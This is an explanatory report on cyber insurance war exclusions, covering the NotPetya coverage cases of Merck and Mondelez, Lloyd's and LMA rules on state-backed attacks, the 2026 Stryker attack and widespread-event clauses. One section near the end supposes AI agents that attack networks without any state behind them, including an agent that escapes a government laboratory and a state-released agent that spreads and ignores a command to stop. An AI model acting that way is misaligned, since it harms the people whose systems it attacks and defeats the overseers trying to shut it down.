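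Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military, and a few hours later the White House did the same, calling the attack "part of the Kremlin's ongoing effort to destabilize Ukraine". Canada and Australia also blamed Russia that month, according to Garrie and Rosen (2019). Russia denied responsibility. The malware had also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which led some researchers to doubt that Moscow was responsible.

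### Merck's policies and the exclusion

Moss and Cummings put Merck's alleged loss at $1.4 billion in *Lessons from Merck v. Ace*. The company had 26 property policies, stacked in three layers, with $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million retention. They were "all risks" policies, which cover any cause of damage they do not exclude, and they counted corrupted data and software as damage. They also covered income lost when a "malicious act directed at" the company stopped its computers. NotPetya was not aimed at Merck in particular, but the appeal judges accepted without discussion that the claim qualified under both clauses unless an exclusion applied.

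On a $1.4 billion loss, the insurers would together have owed at most $1.25 billion. PCS's $2 billion estimate of Merck's insured loss includes the full $1.75 billion limit of these policies, so it may be several hundred million dollars too high. Eight insurers were still disputing Merck's claim when the appeal judges heard the case in February 2023. They had sold $699,475,000 of the cover, just under 40% of the total. Each had insured a share of one or more layers, so the amount it would owe depended on how far up the layers the loss reached.

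Every policy excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or sovereign power, by military, naval or air forces, or by an agent acting on behalf of any of these. *Insurance in Times of War* (Masters, 2022) reproduces a further sentence under which the exclusion applied even if other causes had contributed to the loss. An insurer that proved a hostile act by Russia would therefore not have to prove that it was the only cause.

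Merck notified its insurers in July 2017, and they reserved their rights. The insurers first cited the war exclusion in March 2018, a month after the British and American statements. Merck sued on 2 August, and most of the insurers formally refused to pay on 20 August. The insurers' consultant, Kroll, had concluded "with high confidence" that people working for or on behalf of Russia were very likely behind the attack. Covington (2023), the law firm that represented Merck, says that the company sued more than 30 insurers and that more than 20 of them had settled by May 2023.

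### The trial ruling

On appeal, the insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit NotPetya. They relied on "hostile", which they read as covering any government action that showed ill will or a desire to harm. On that reading, the case would depend almost entirely on whether Russia was responsible, because nobody doubted that the attack showed ill will. The Hamas rocket case may have encouraged them. In that case, a federal appeals court refused in 2019 to apply a war exclusion because Hamas was not a sovereign government. New America's *Are State-sponsored Cyber Attacks Covered by Your Insurance?* points out that Russia plainly is one.

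Merck argued that the malware's origin was unclear and that the insurers could not show that the exclusion, read narrowly, applied to this kind of loss.

Judge Thomas Walsh ruled for Merck on 6 December 2021, in a decision that became public the following month, according to S&P Global. He decided the point as a question of law, without a trial. Starting from dictionary definitions, he accepted that "warlike" can only mean "like war" and that "hostile" describes the conduct of an enemy. He noted that no court had applied a war exclusion to anything close to these facts.

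Judge Walsh also found that the insurers had left the exclusion virtually unchanged for years, even though they knew that cyberattacks had become more common and that some came from governments. He concluded that Merck was entitled to assume the exclusion covered only "traditional forms of warfare".

Critics objected that the word "traditional" appears nowhere in the policies. One of them, Menapace, told AM Best (2022) that insurers wrote the war exclusion when weapons were different, and that nobody would expect them to update it for modern missiles. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) calls the judgment "sparsely reasoned". The missile comparison has some force, since no insurer can list every future weapon. But missiles are mostly military weapons, while ordinary criminals use malware every day, so a customer reading "warlike action" has less reason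 to think of malware.

### The appeal ruling

Three judges of the Appellate Division upheld the result on 1 May 2023. Under New Jersey law, a policyholder must show that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies. Courts read exclusions narrowly. If a clause has two reasonable meanings, they choose the one that favours the policyholder.

The judges recited that last rule but did not rely on it, because they thought the wording was plain. In their view, the exclusion required military action, and the insurers could win only by stretching "hostile" to "its outer limit". The exclusion did not cover an attack on a maker of accounting software and its commercial customers, whether a government or a private group had launched it.

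No earlier court had interpreted this exact wording or applied a war exclusion to a cyberattack, so the judges compared NotPetya with older losses.

| Case | Loss | Did the court treat it as war? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt (1920) | A German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing an insured passenger | Yes | A government's navy sank the ship during a war |
| Queen Insurance (1922) | Two ships in a wartime convoy collided | No | Bad navigation caused the collision, and the voyages were commercial |
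| Stanbery (1953) | A mine killed an American soldier in Korea | Yes | Korea was a war in the ordinary sense of the word |
| International Dairy (1970) | A flare dropped from an aircraft set fire to a milk plant near Saigon | Yes | The flare was part of military operations |
| Pan Am (1974) | Hijackers took over an airliner, which was later blown up | No | War means hostilities between governments |
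| Holiday Inns (1983) | Fighting damaged a hotel in Beirut | No | The fighters were factions, not states |
| Diamond Shamrock (1992) | Veterans claimed for exposure to the herbicide Agent Orange | Yes | The herbicide's only purpose was to wage war in Vietnam |
| Universal Cable (2019) | Hamas rockets fired into Israel caused losses to a television company | No | Hamas was not a sovereign government |

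The insurers relied on the Agent Orange case, because the exclusion there did not mention herbicides, just as theirs did not mention cyberattacks. The judges replied that the case concerned soldiers harmed by a weapon of war in a war zone. They relied more on the convoy case, where the ships were sailing together only because of a war. That link was too remote to make their collision a war loss, and the judges thought NotPetya's link to any military objective was also too weak.

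The Lusitania case is harder for Merck. The dead passenger was a civilian on a commercial ship, and the New York courts still found that he had died in a war, so a victim's civilian status is not enough to defeat the exclusion. The cases differ in that Germany and Britain were openly at war in 1915, whereas the New Jersey judges said that NotPetya took place "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict". That is probably the most contestable step in the opinion, because the White House had called NotPetya evidence of Russia's involvement in "the ongoing conflict" in Ukraine. In an essay discussed on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier (2022), Wheeler and Wolff reached the same result as the judges for a different reason. They thought NotPetya was an act of war, but that Merck was a noncombatant outside the theatre of conflict.

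Judge Walsh's trial ruling reasoned that an insurer that wanted to exclude cyberattacks had to say so. The appeal judges asked whether an attack was connected to military action, and they refused to spell out which cyberattacks might qualify. If an army disabled a country's power grid with malware an hour before invading, a factory there that lost production and was insured under the old wording would have a good claim under the trial ruling, but might well lose under the appeal ruling.

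### The settlement

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to hear the insurers' appeal. On 3 January 2024, just before oral argument was due, three insurers told the court that they had settled, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The terms are confidential, including how much of the disputed $699 million Merck received. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) cites Bloomberg Law for the deal. The Supreme Court of New Jersey formally ended the appeals in an order dated 23 January, *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2024).

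The insurers had a reason to settle beyond this one claim, because they sold policies with similar exclusions to many other customers. A loss in the state's highest court would have carried more weight elsewhere than a loss in the Appellate Division. The May 2023 ruling still stands. Because the judges approved it for publication, trial courts in New Jersey must follow it. Courts in other states may consider it but don't have to follow it.

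### Mondelez v. Zurich

Mondelez, which makes Oreo biscuits and Cadbury chocolate, lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops to NotPetya. It claimed more than $100 million under an all-risk property policy from Zurich American, which was also one of the last insurers to keep contesting Merck's claim. The policy covered damage from "the malicious introduction of a machine code or instruction". Its war exclusion was nearly the same as Merck's, but it applied to losses caused "directly or indirectly" by a hostile or warlike action. That wording could have helped Zurich argue that the exclusion applied to losses far from Ukraine.

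Zurich refused Mondelez's claim on 1 June 2018, relying only on the war exclusion, and withdrew the refusal on 18 July. Masters suggests that Zurich may have withdrawn it because it had publicly described NotPetya as ransomware in March. Mondelez said Zurich had also promised a $10 million advance and never paid it. Zurich renewed its refusal on 9 October with additional defences, and Mondelez sued in Illinois the next day. Lawfare's *What Mondelez v. Zurich May Reveal About Cyber Insurance* reports that the complaint called the later defences an improper attempt to "mend" the original refusal.

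Mondelez also argued that Zurich had offered no technical or forensic proof that Russia was responsible. Ferland explains in *Cyber Insurance – What Coverage in Case of an Alleged Act of War?* that, in a civil case, Zurich needed to show only that Russian responsibility was more likely than not. Zurich could cite the statements of several governments, but those governments had not published the intelligence behind them, and a private company could hardly force them to release it. Courts had never decided how much weight to give such statements as evidence. Ferland thought the exclusion should fail even if Zurich proved that Russia did it, because Mondelez had bought explicit cover for malicious code.

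The jury trial was under way by 13 October 2022 (Wood, 2022, *Zurich War Exclusion Didn't Apply To Cyber Hack, Jury Hears*). Jurors had to consider the war exclusion and how many times the policy limit applied. NotPetya had reached Mondelez through two separate infections, each shutting down a different set of servers, and the policy defined an occurrence as a "discrete event". Counting the infections as two events could have given Mondelez a second limit.

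Mondelez and Zurich announced a settlement on 27 October, the day the trial was due to close (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms. Craig Dunn of the broker Aon told The Record that Zurich had been "in a bit of hot water" while Mondelez felt fairly confident. Many insurers had hoped the case would set a precedent (Reinsurance News, *Zurich settles NotPetya cyber lawsuit*), but a settlement does not set one.

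### What the courts left undecided

Neither case produced a finding on who made NotPetya. The parties in Merck's case disputed it, but both New Jersey courts held that the exclusion did not apply even if Russia was responsible, so they did not need to decide. Insurers still have no court ruling on what evidence would be enough to exclude an attack because a government launched it.

Both disputes also concerned property insurance. Merck had a separate cyber policy, which paid out $250 million, according to Artemis' *Merck & silent cyber impacts drove Petya industry loss*. Many cyber policies also exclude war, but a court might read those exclusions differently. A property customer can plausibly say that it never connected the words "hostile action" with malware, while a cyber customer would expect the exclusions to be mostly about computer attacks. On the other hand, a broad reading could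 remove much of the cover that the cyber customer bought, and courts tend to resist that.

The rulings also interpreted old wording, which insurers were free to replace. Lloyd's of London, a market where many specialist insurers do business, had published exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks before the appeal judges ruled. Commercial Risk's *Cyber war debate rumbles on as Merck settles with insurers* found that buyers were still frustrated in 2024 by how inconsistently insurers treated cyber war.

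### Silent cover and the Lloyd's rule

NotPetya's largest insured losses fell on property insurers, most of which had not intended to insure cyberattacks. Covington's *The Noise About "Silent Cyber" Insurance Coverage* (2020) explains that all-risk policies can cover cyber losses without mentioning them, so an insurer could owe money for malware damage it had never considered.

In 2018, PCS attributed about 90% of the insured losses to silent cover, close to Swiss Re's 85%. Both shares depend on a broad definition of "silent". Merck's property policies expressly covered corrupted data and software, and Covington describes them as expressly covering cyber losses. If Merck's $1.75 billion counted as affirmative cover, PCS's silent share would fall from 90% to about a third. Mondelez's policy also named malicious code. Neither company's policies made clear whether the war exclusion applied to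 malware.

Whatever the cover is called, most of NotPetya's cost fell outside cyber insurance and so barely affected its prices. US cyber insurers' loss ratios were still low in 2017, the year of what the White House called the most expensive cyberattack in history.

Regulators and insurers then tried to separate the two kinds of cover. In January 2019, Insurance Journal reported, Britain's insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, wrote to insurers that they should have plans to reduce unintended cyber exposure. The insurers Merck had sued included at least eleven Lloyd's syndicates, the groups of investors that take on risks at Lloyd's. That July, Lloyd's told its insurers that every policy must either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them. Its term for a silent policy, one that did neither, was "non-affirmative".

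The rule first applied to policies that began on or after 1 January 2020 and covered customers' own property. Lloyd's planned to extend it to the remaining types of insurance by July 2021 (Budaly, 2020, *Lloyd's To Phase In 'Silent' Cyber-Cover Guard By July 2021*).

Suppose a factory's property policy covers fire but does not mention computers, and malware makes a furnace overheat and burn the building down. Under the Lloyd's rule, the insurer has to make clear when it sells the policy whether it covers such a fire. If the policy covers it, the insurer can charge for that risk and include it when estimating how much one attack could cost. If the policy excludes it, the factory knows in advance that it needs other insurance, though it may not buy any. An insurer could comply with the rule by removing cover that its customers had been getting at no extra charge.

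The rule probably made cyber premiums a better measure of cyber losses, because property insurers had to either price these losses openly or leave them to cyber insurers. But it would not have prevented either lawsuit, since both property policies already covered damage to data. Merck and Mondelez disputed whether a state-backed attack counted as war, and a policy could explicitly cover malware and still leave that question open.

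## What do the newer exclusions for state-backed attacks remove?

Merck won partly because its property insurers relied on an old war exclusion that did not mention cyberattacks. Cyber insurers now use exclusions that mention them. The standard versions remove coverage for cyberattacks that a state carries out as part of a war and for state cyberattacks that badly disrupt a country. Most versions still leave smaller state-backed attacks covered.

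### What Lloyd's required

In August 2022, Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381, which told its syndicates to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies starting in March 2023. Lloyd's (2022) told a US Treasury committee that December that syndicates had to exclude losses from war, and from state-backed attacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security. Their policies also had to make clear whether they covered computers outside the impaired state, provide a robust basis for attributing attacks, and define their key terms. A syndicate could ask for an exemption.

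These were minimum requirements, so an insurer could exclude more. Lloyd's follow-up bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), sorted the clauses in use into seven types and banned some of them. Since January 2025, syndicates may not use a clause that covers wartime cyberattacks on computers outside the warring countries. Syndicates that want to sell this cover must grant it explicitly, for example in a separate product. Syndicates also report twice a year which types of clause they have used, so Lloyd's can track how much cover for state-backed attacks the market has sold.

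### The four model clauses

Most insurers could start from existing model clauses. The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's, had published four in November 2021, numbered LMA 5564 to 5567, and revised them on 18 January 2023. The table compares the revised versions, *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) and its companions No. 2, No. 3 and No. 4.

| Clause | Always excluded | Excluded only if the attack seriously impairs a state | Limit for other state-backed attacks | Computers outside the impaired state |
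|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (LMA 5564) | War and every state-backed attack | Not relevant | No cover | Not covered |
| No. 2 (LMA 5565) | War, and state-backed attacks that are part of a war or of immediate preparation for one | All other state-backed attacks | Special limits per attack and per year | Not covered |
| No. 3 (LMA 5566) | Same as No. 2 | Same as No. 2 | Full policy limit | Not covered |
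| No. 4 (LMA 5567) | Same as No. 2 | Same as No. 2 | Full policy limit | Covered, unless the attack is part of a war |

If the insurer leaves the special limits in No. 2 blank, the policy covers no state-backed attacks at all, just like No. 1.

The clauses define a "cyber operation" as an attack that a state carries out, directs or controls to disrupt a computer or to copy, alter or destroy information. Spying therefore counts, even if it damages nothing. War means armed conflict involving physical force, so two countries that only hack each other are not at war under these clauses.

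The clauses treat a country as impaired, and call it an "impacted state", when an attack has a "major detrimental impact" on its security or defence, or on its functioning because the attack disrupts an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities. The clauses do not define "major". An insurer would probably struggle to invoke the exclusion if an attack stopped a country's card payments for an afternoon, but would have a good case if payments stopped for three weeks. The outcome for a three-day stoppage is hard to predict.

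Many insurers have written their own variants. The association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025) lists more than 30 wordings that it has checked against the Lloyd's rules. Most work like No. 4, and only the two versions of No. 1 exclude every state-backed attack. Some wordings from AIG and Zurich do not apply the impaired-state exclusion where the attack affects only the insured organisation. Under those wordings, an electricity company's policy might still pay if a state-backed attack on that company alone blacked out a country.

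### Who has to prove that a state was responsible?

The LMA publishes an A version of each clause, with a paragraph on attribution, and a B version without one. Under an A version, a disputed claim would go roughly as follows:

1. The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies, including that a state carried out, directed or controlled the attack.
2. The insurer and the policyholder consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available to them, which could include forensic reports and research by security companies.
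3. If the government of the country where the affected computers are located has officially blamed another state, that statement can count as evidence, but it does not settle the question.
4. If no government has blamed anyone, the insurer can still try to prove its case with other evidence. The clause gives it no right to withhold payment while it waits for a government to speak.

The original 2021 wordings were much harsher on policyholders. Under *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, a government's attribution was the "primary but not exclusive factor" in deciding whether a state was responsible. Until the government made an attribution, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and the parties agreed that "during this period no loss shall be paid". The insurer had to prove state responsibility by other means only if the government declined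 to attribute the attack, said it was unable to, or took unreasonably long. A firm with its systems down could have waited months for money it needed within days.

The 2023 A versions dropped that sentence. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023), an alternative from the German reinsurer Munich Re, is closer to the 2021 rule. It lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference until the government of the impaired state attributes the attack, though it does not expressly suspend payment. Under the LMA clauses, the relevant government is instead that of the country where the damaged computer is.

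Under a B version, the parties have only the general rule that the insurer must prove an exclusion applies. Lloyd's still requires syndicates that use a B version to explain how they expect to handle attribution. Some other policies name the bodies whose findings count, such as the FBI or the intelligence agencies of G7 countries, according to Mula's *Iran, Cyber War and Your Policy*, an insurance broker's guide.

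An insurer may pay for the emergency response before anyone knows who was responsible for the attack. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes insurers sending in their experts and advancing response costs while reserving the right to refuse the claim later. This helps the policyholder through the first days but does little to replace lost income.

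### Would the clauses have excluded NotPetya?

Suppose a manufacturer had a $20 million cyber policy in 2017 and lost $12 million to NotPetya, including $2 million on computers in Ukraine. If the policy used clause No. 2, it would have a special limit of $5 million for state-backed attacks. The table ignores the retention and assumes that the insurer can prove Russia was responsible. Without that proof, the policy would pay $12 million under every clause.

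| How a court classifies NotPetya | No. 1 | No. 2 | No. 3 | No. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a war | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Not part of a war, but seriously impaired Ukraine | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Neither | $0 | $5 million | $12 million | $12 million |

The insurer would have a better chance of proving Russian responsibility than the Merck litigation might suggest, because several governments blamed the Russian military. *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, by Kennedys, a law firm that works for insurers, argues that lack of attribution was a weaker defence for policyholders than many people thought. But the American and British statements came more than seven months after the attack. Under the 2021 wording, an insurer could have relied on a reasonable inference that Russia was responsible and paid nothing until those statements were made.

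Whether NotPetya was part of a war is harder to decide. Ukraine was fighting Russian-backed separatists in 2017, which probably meets the clauses' definition of war, and the White House linked the malware to that conflict. The New Jersey judges thought NotPetya fell outside any armed conflict, but they were interpreting a different exclusion. An insurer would have a stronger case under the newer wording because it would only have to show that the operation was part of a war, not that the attack itself was a military action against the policyholder.

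No. 4 is the most generous clause because it makes an exception for computers outside the impaired state. That exception applies only to attacks excluded because they impaired a state, so it would not help Merck if NotPetya counted as part of a war. Merck's machines in New Jersey could then be uninsured, even though they seem to be the kind of computers the exception should protect.

### The attack on Stryker

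The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Eleven days later, attackers wiped computers and phones at Stryker, an American medical device maker with about 56,000 employees. According to Mula, they had obtained administrators' credentials for Microsoft Intune, a service companies use to manage employees' devices, and sent the command IT departments use to erase stolen laptops.

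A group called Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data in the attack on Stryker. Nobody had independently confirmed those figures when Vos analysed the attack in *From silence to Stryker* for Moody's, which sells risk models to insurers. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, refers to thousands of devices. Stryker said in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that the attack had disrupted its operations worldwide but had not affected its products. It later reported a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

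The evidence of Iranian responsibility grew over the following week. On the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible, according to Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026). On 19 March, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites used by Iran's intelligence ministry. It said the ministry had used one of them to claim credit for an attack on an American medical technology company, a clear reference to Stryker, but did not state outright that the ministry had carried out the attack. Four days later, *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) still reported no formal US determination.

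An insurer would probably not need one. Under an A version of the LMA clauses, it could combine the Justice Department's statement, Handala's claim and the work of security researchers, who widely regard Handala as a front for the ministry. This evidence might be enough to show that the attack was more likely than not a state operation, in which case Clause No. 1 would exclude the loss.

Under the other three clauses, coverage would depend mainly on whether the attack was part of the war. The insurer could point out that one warring state had attacked a company with a $450 million contract to supply the other's military, and that Handala described the attack as retaliation. Stryker could reply that it makes hospital equipment and that revenge against a private company did nothing to help Iran's armed forces. The clauses do not define "part of a war", and Mula expects such questions may end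 up in court.

If the attack was not part of the war, it was probably covered. Vos thinks an attack on one company, however severe, is likely to fall below the threshold in most exclusions. Mula reports that emergency responders in at least one US state lost a system for transmitting heart readings, but that is far from a major impact on the functioning of the United States.

LMA 5567 excludes attacks of any size that are part of a war, but some commentary mentions only its test of "major detrimental impact". Araullo describes the clause this way, and Rosanes (2026), in *Iran hacking charges put cyber war exclusions back in focus*, writes that it excludes a state-linked attack only if the attack has such an impact.

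The omission makes no difference to the case Rosanes discusses. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, an Iranian firm, over intrusions into 144 American universities and at least 42 companies. The companies spent more than $20 million on investigation and repair. The campaign ran until at least December 2017, when the United States and Iran were not at war, so clause No. 4 would not have excluded those losses. Clause No. 1 could have excluded losses from the intrusions that the Iranian state directed or controlled.

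Stryker also had offices in many countries, and more than 4,100 employees in Cork, Ireland, reportedly went home after the attack. The type of clause that Lloyd's banned from 2025 would have covered losses on Irish computers even if the attack was part of the war, because Ireland was not fighting in it. No. 4 would exclude those losses along with the American ones.

Neither Stryker nor any insurer appears to have said publicly whether the company had cyber insurance, or whether an insurer has invoked a war exclusion. If it had a large programme, its insurers might disagree about whether the attack was excluded. Araullo cites a warning from the broker Marsh that some clients have five or more different war exclusions in one stack of policies. Such a firm could collect on its first $10 million of cover and be refused the next $10 million for the same attack.

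Hospitals that lost income because they depended on Stryker might also claim on their own policies. Mula suggests an American hospital could argue that its computers were not in Iran, "the impacted state". This argument would not work under the LMA clauses, because the impacted state is the country the attack harmed, which was not Iran.

### Policyholders' objections and Lloyd's reply

Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, accused Lloyd's in *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022) of trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. That description is fair, because the new exclusions can remove cover for an attack that involves no armed conflict, whereas the old one did not stop Merck from winning its coverage case.

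Critics also thought the 2021 definition of war was too broad because it included damage by order of "any government or public or local authority". *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022), by the law firm Bradley, warned that this could cover the actions of Hamas, which a federal appeals court had refused to treat as a sovereign government. The 2023 clauses dropped the phrase. They also dropped an exclusion for retaliatory cyber operations between any of seven named countries, including the United States, Russia and China. In some versions, that exclusion had applied even without serious damage. In *Moving towards clarity*, Marsh argued on its clients' behalf that the clauses should not inadvertently exclude attacks unrelated to war, and it worked with Munich Re on new wording.

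Lloyd's said in its 2024 bulletin that state-backed attacks may be designed to disrupt other countries and so cause losses for many policyholders at once. It wanted syndicates to cover such attacks in a "controlled and measurable way" and offered to support those that developed explicit cover. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2023) similarly argues that cyber insurance is more exposed to widespread, correlated losses than any other kind.

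This is a good argument for excluding attacks that cripple a country, because an insurer cannot easily build up enough capital to pay for them. It does less to justify clause No. 1, under which a firm loses its cover even if a foreign intelligence service steals files from that firm alone. Lloyd's permits that clause but does not require it. Lloyd's concedes that correlated losses can come from other sources, and that some state-backed attacks do not carry that risk. If the aim is to limit accumulation, the number of victims matters more than who launched the attack.

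### When no state is behind the attack

By definition, no state directs or controls an ownerless AI agent, so its attacks are not "cyber operations". The exclusions for state-backed attacks therefore should not apply, however much damage the agent does. If such an agent shut down a country's hospitals for a month, an insurer using clause No. 4 could not rely on the impaired-state exclusion. The insurer would need another exclusion, such as one for widespread events, which can apply even when no state is involved.

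The insurer would have to prove that a state was behind the agent; the policyholder would not have to prove that it was ownerless. The insurer would also have less evidence than in the Stryker case, where investigators could trace the website on which a group boasted about the attack.

War could still lead to a dispute, because the clauses separately exclude losses "directly or indirectly arising from a war" without mentioning who launched the attack. If a missile destroyed the data centre from which a company controls its AI agents, and the agents carried on breaking into other firms' networks, an insurer could argue that the resulting losses arose indirectly from the war. The policyholder would reply that the clauses have a separate paragraph on wartime cyberattacks, which would be almost pointless if the general words already covered them. Since courts read exclusions narrowly, the policyholder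 would probably have the better argument.

**A state released the agent and lost control of it.** Suppose an intelligence agency sends an agent to steal files from a foreign ministry, and the agent copies itself onto commercial networks and ignores the command to stop. The insurer could argue that the state used the agent, and that the clauses cover any operation "by" a state, even one the state no longer controls. NotPetya also spread without anyone steering it, but it followed fixed instructions, whereas an AI agent might choose new victims and methods that its makers never intended. A court would probably connect the thefts of the first few weeks to the state's operation, but it might not connect an attack two years later, when the state was itself trying to shut the agent down.

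The escape of an agent from a government laboratory during testing would be easier to classify. It would probably not be a cyber operation, because the state would not have used the agent to disrupt anything or steal information.

Even if a court blamed the state for everything the agent did, clauses No. 3 and No. 4 would exclude the losses only if the agent's attacks were part of a war or seriously impaired a country. Endemic attacks that cost each victim a modest amount might never do either, at least not at any identifiable moment. Vos asks whether many separate attacks on individual companies could together reach the threshold. With human hackers, an insurer would have to show that the attacks were one operation. That might be easier with an AI agent that a state released once, because the insurer could trace every later theft to that release.

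If a government knows that the agent runs on servers in its territory and does nothing about it, the exclusion should not apply, because tolerating an attacker is not the same as directing or controlling it. The exclusion could apply if the government supplied the agent with computing power in return for a say in its targets. The 2021 clauses excluded attacks "on behalf of" a state, which might have covered an agent that kept serving a government's interests without taking its orders. That argument is harder to make under the 2023 wording.

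**The governments disagree.** The victims' government might blame a rival state, while the rival insists that the agent is ownerless. Under an A version of the exclusion, the victims' government's statement would count as evidence, but the insurer would still have to persuade a court. Simmons & Simmons suggest that it may be easier to show that a state backs an organisation than that it sponsored a particular attack. An AI agent may have no organisation to investigate, and its code might reveal who built it but not who, if anyone, was giving it orders when it attacked.

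## How do insurers limit losses that strike many customers at once?

Exclusions for state-backed attacks depend on who launched an attack, but a faulty software update or a cloud failure can harm thousands of firms without any attacker. Insurers limit such losses with clauses that depend on what failed, how many customers the failure affected or how long it lasted. They use computer models to estimate what one event could still cost them, and pass part of that cost to reinsurers and investors.

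### Infrastructure exclusions

Firms in the same region usually rely on the same power grid, phone networks and internet connections, and many cyber policies exclude losses caused by a failure of any of these. According to Currat and colleagues, policies typically make an exception for a power cut caused directly by a cyber incident on the policyholder's own systems. A policy could therefore pay if hackers broke into a factory's network and cut its power, but it probably would not if they blacked out the whole region, even if the factory lost the same amount.

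Currat and colleagues cite work by FERMA, the European federation of risk managers, which found that these exclusions are among the least understood parts of cyber policies. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as infrastructure. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Bracewell, warns that insurers may argue that a service as widely used as Microsoft 365 is infrastructure, not a supplier. That argument would be weak where the policy lists only internet, telecoms and utility providers as infrastructure.

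### Widespread-event clauses

Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) describes an endorsement that sorts all cyber incidents into two groups. A "limited-impact event" follows the policy's ordinary terms. A widespread event has its own limit, retention and coinsurance, which the customer agrees when buying the policy. Chubb lists four causes:

- attacks that enter through trusted software, as NotPetya did;
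- attacks through a severe flaw that criminals discover before anyone else (a "zero-day");
- attacks through a severe known flaw that victims have not patched;
- other events that can hit a very large number of firms, such as an outage at a major cloud provider.

Suppose a firm's cyber policy has a $10 million limit and a $100,000 retention, but for widespread events the limit falls to $2 million, the retention rises to $250,000 and the firm pays 20% coinsurance. An attack costs the firm $3 million. If the attack hits only that firm, the insurer pays $2.9 million. If it is a widespread event, the loss above the retention is $2.75 million and the insurer's 80% share is $2.2 million, but the limit caps the payment at $2 million. The firm therefore bears $1 million instead of $100,000. Chubb reduces this effect slightly by not counting emergency response costs against the lower limit until someone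 has established that the event is widespread.

Some insurers remove almost all cover for such events. Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) leaves only cover for identity theft expenses. It applies when a "related" hacking attack affects 150 other customers with the same cover within 90 days of the first discovery. Attacks are related if they share an actor, a method, a vulnerability or an affected vendor. Attacks that trick the customer's staff into taking further action, as many phishing attacks do, don't count. The exclusion applies only to hacking, so a supplier's faulty update should not trigger it.

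The test counts only the insurer's own customers, so the same attack could be excluded at a large insurer and covered at one that has sold only 120 of these policies. A firm comparing quotes cannot tell how likely the exclusion is to apply unless it knows how many customers each insurer has and what software they use. An early victim could also lose its cover because of attacks on other firms two months later.

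The wording might even apply to ordinary crime, since any one of the shared features is enough. An insurer with 100,000 policies and Coalition's 2025 claims rate of 1.54% receives about 380 claims every 90 days. If 151 of those came from criminals who had all used the same method, such as logging in with stolen passwords, the insurer could argue that they were one widespread event and apply a clause meant for catastrophes to a steady stream of attacks. Courts would probably resist this reading, because it would remove much of what the customer had paid for, but Bracewell notes that they have not yet tested widespread-event clauses.

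### Software left unpatched

Chubb has a separate clause for customers who leave known software flaws unpatched. Once a flaw appears in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the customer has 45 days to install the patch. The customer's share of any loss caused by the flaw then rises in steps at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days. If the shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, a firm that lost $1 million through a flaw published 100 days earlier would pay $200,000 of it, ignoring the retention.

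The clause reduces accumulation because the insurer pays less to each firm that had not patched an old flaw when criminals use it against thousands of firms, which gives customers a reason to patch beforehand. It does little about fast attacks. Currat and colleagues cite a warning that attackers can now exploit a new critical flaw within hours. A firm hit on the second day would still be inside its grace period, so the insurer would have to rely on the widespread-event terms. Chubb chose 45 days because even well-run firms need time to test patches, and they still need that time when attackers move faster.

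### Failures at suppliers and waiting periods

Basic cover for lost income usually applies only when the policyholder's own systems fail. Losses from a supplier's failure require "dependent" or "contingent" business interruption cover, which often has its own cap, called a sublimit. Payments under a sublimit normally count toward the policy's main limit. For example, Hiscox's *CyberClear Admitted Cyber Coverage Part* covers hardware ruined by tampered software up to a separate amount, and those payments reduce what remains of the main limit.

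Coverage also depends on which supplier fails. Some policies cover any technology provider with which the customer has a written contract, and others cover only providers named in the policy. According to Beazley's guide to its wording, an outage at a company with which the policyholder has no contract does not trigger the policy, even if it disrupts the policyholder's business. A shutdown at one of the policyholder's own customers does not trigger it either.

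Coverage also depends on the cause of the loss. Older policies pay only for a "security failure", such as a break-in or malware. Newer ones often add "system failure", which covers accidents. According to Bracewell, many insurers added this after the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, sometimes with a lower sublimit or only for the customer's own network.

Insurers pay for a covered outage only if it lasts longer than a waiting period. Bracewell puts the usual period at 8 to 12 hours, and sometimes 24 hours or more for supplier failures. The reinsurance broker Marsh Re gives four hours for small firms and 12 or more for large ones, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026). Some policies then cover the whole outage, and others cover only the hours after the waiting period. A firm losing $20,000 an hour in a 36-hour outage, with a 12-hour wait, would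 recover $720,000 under the first rule and $480,000 under the second, before any retention.

### Estimating what one event could cost

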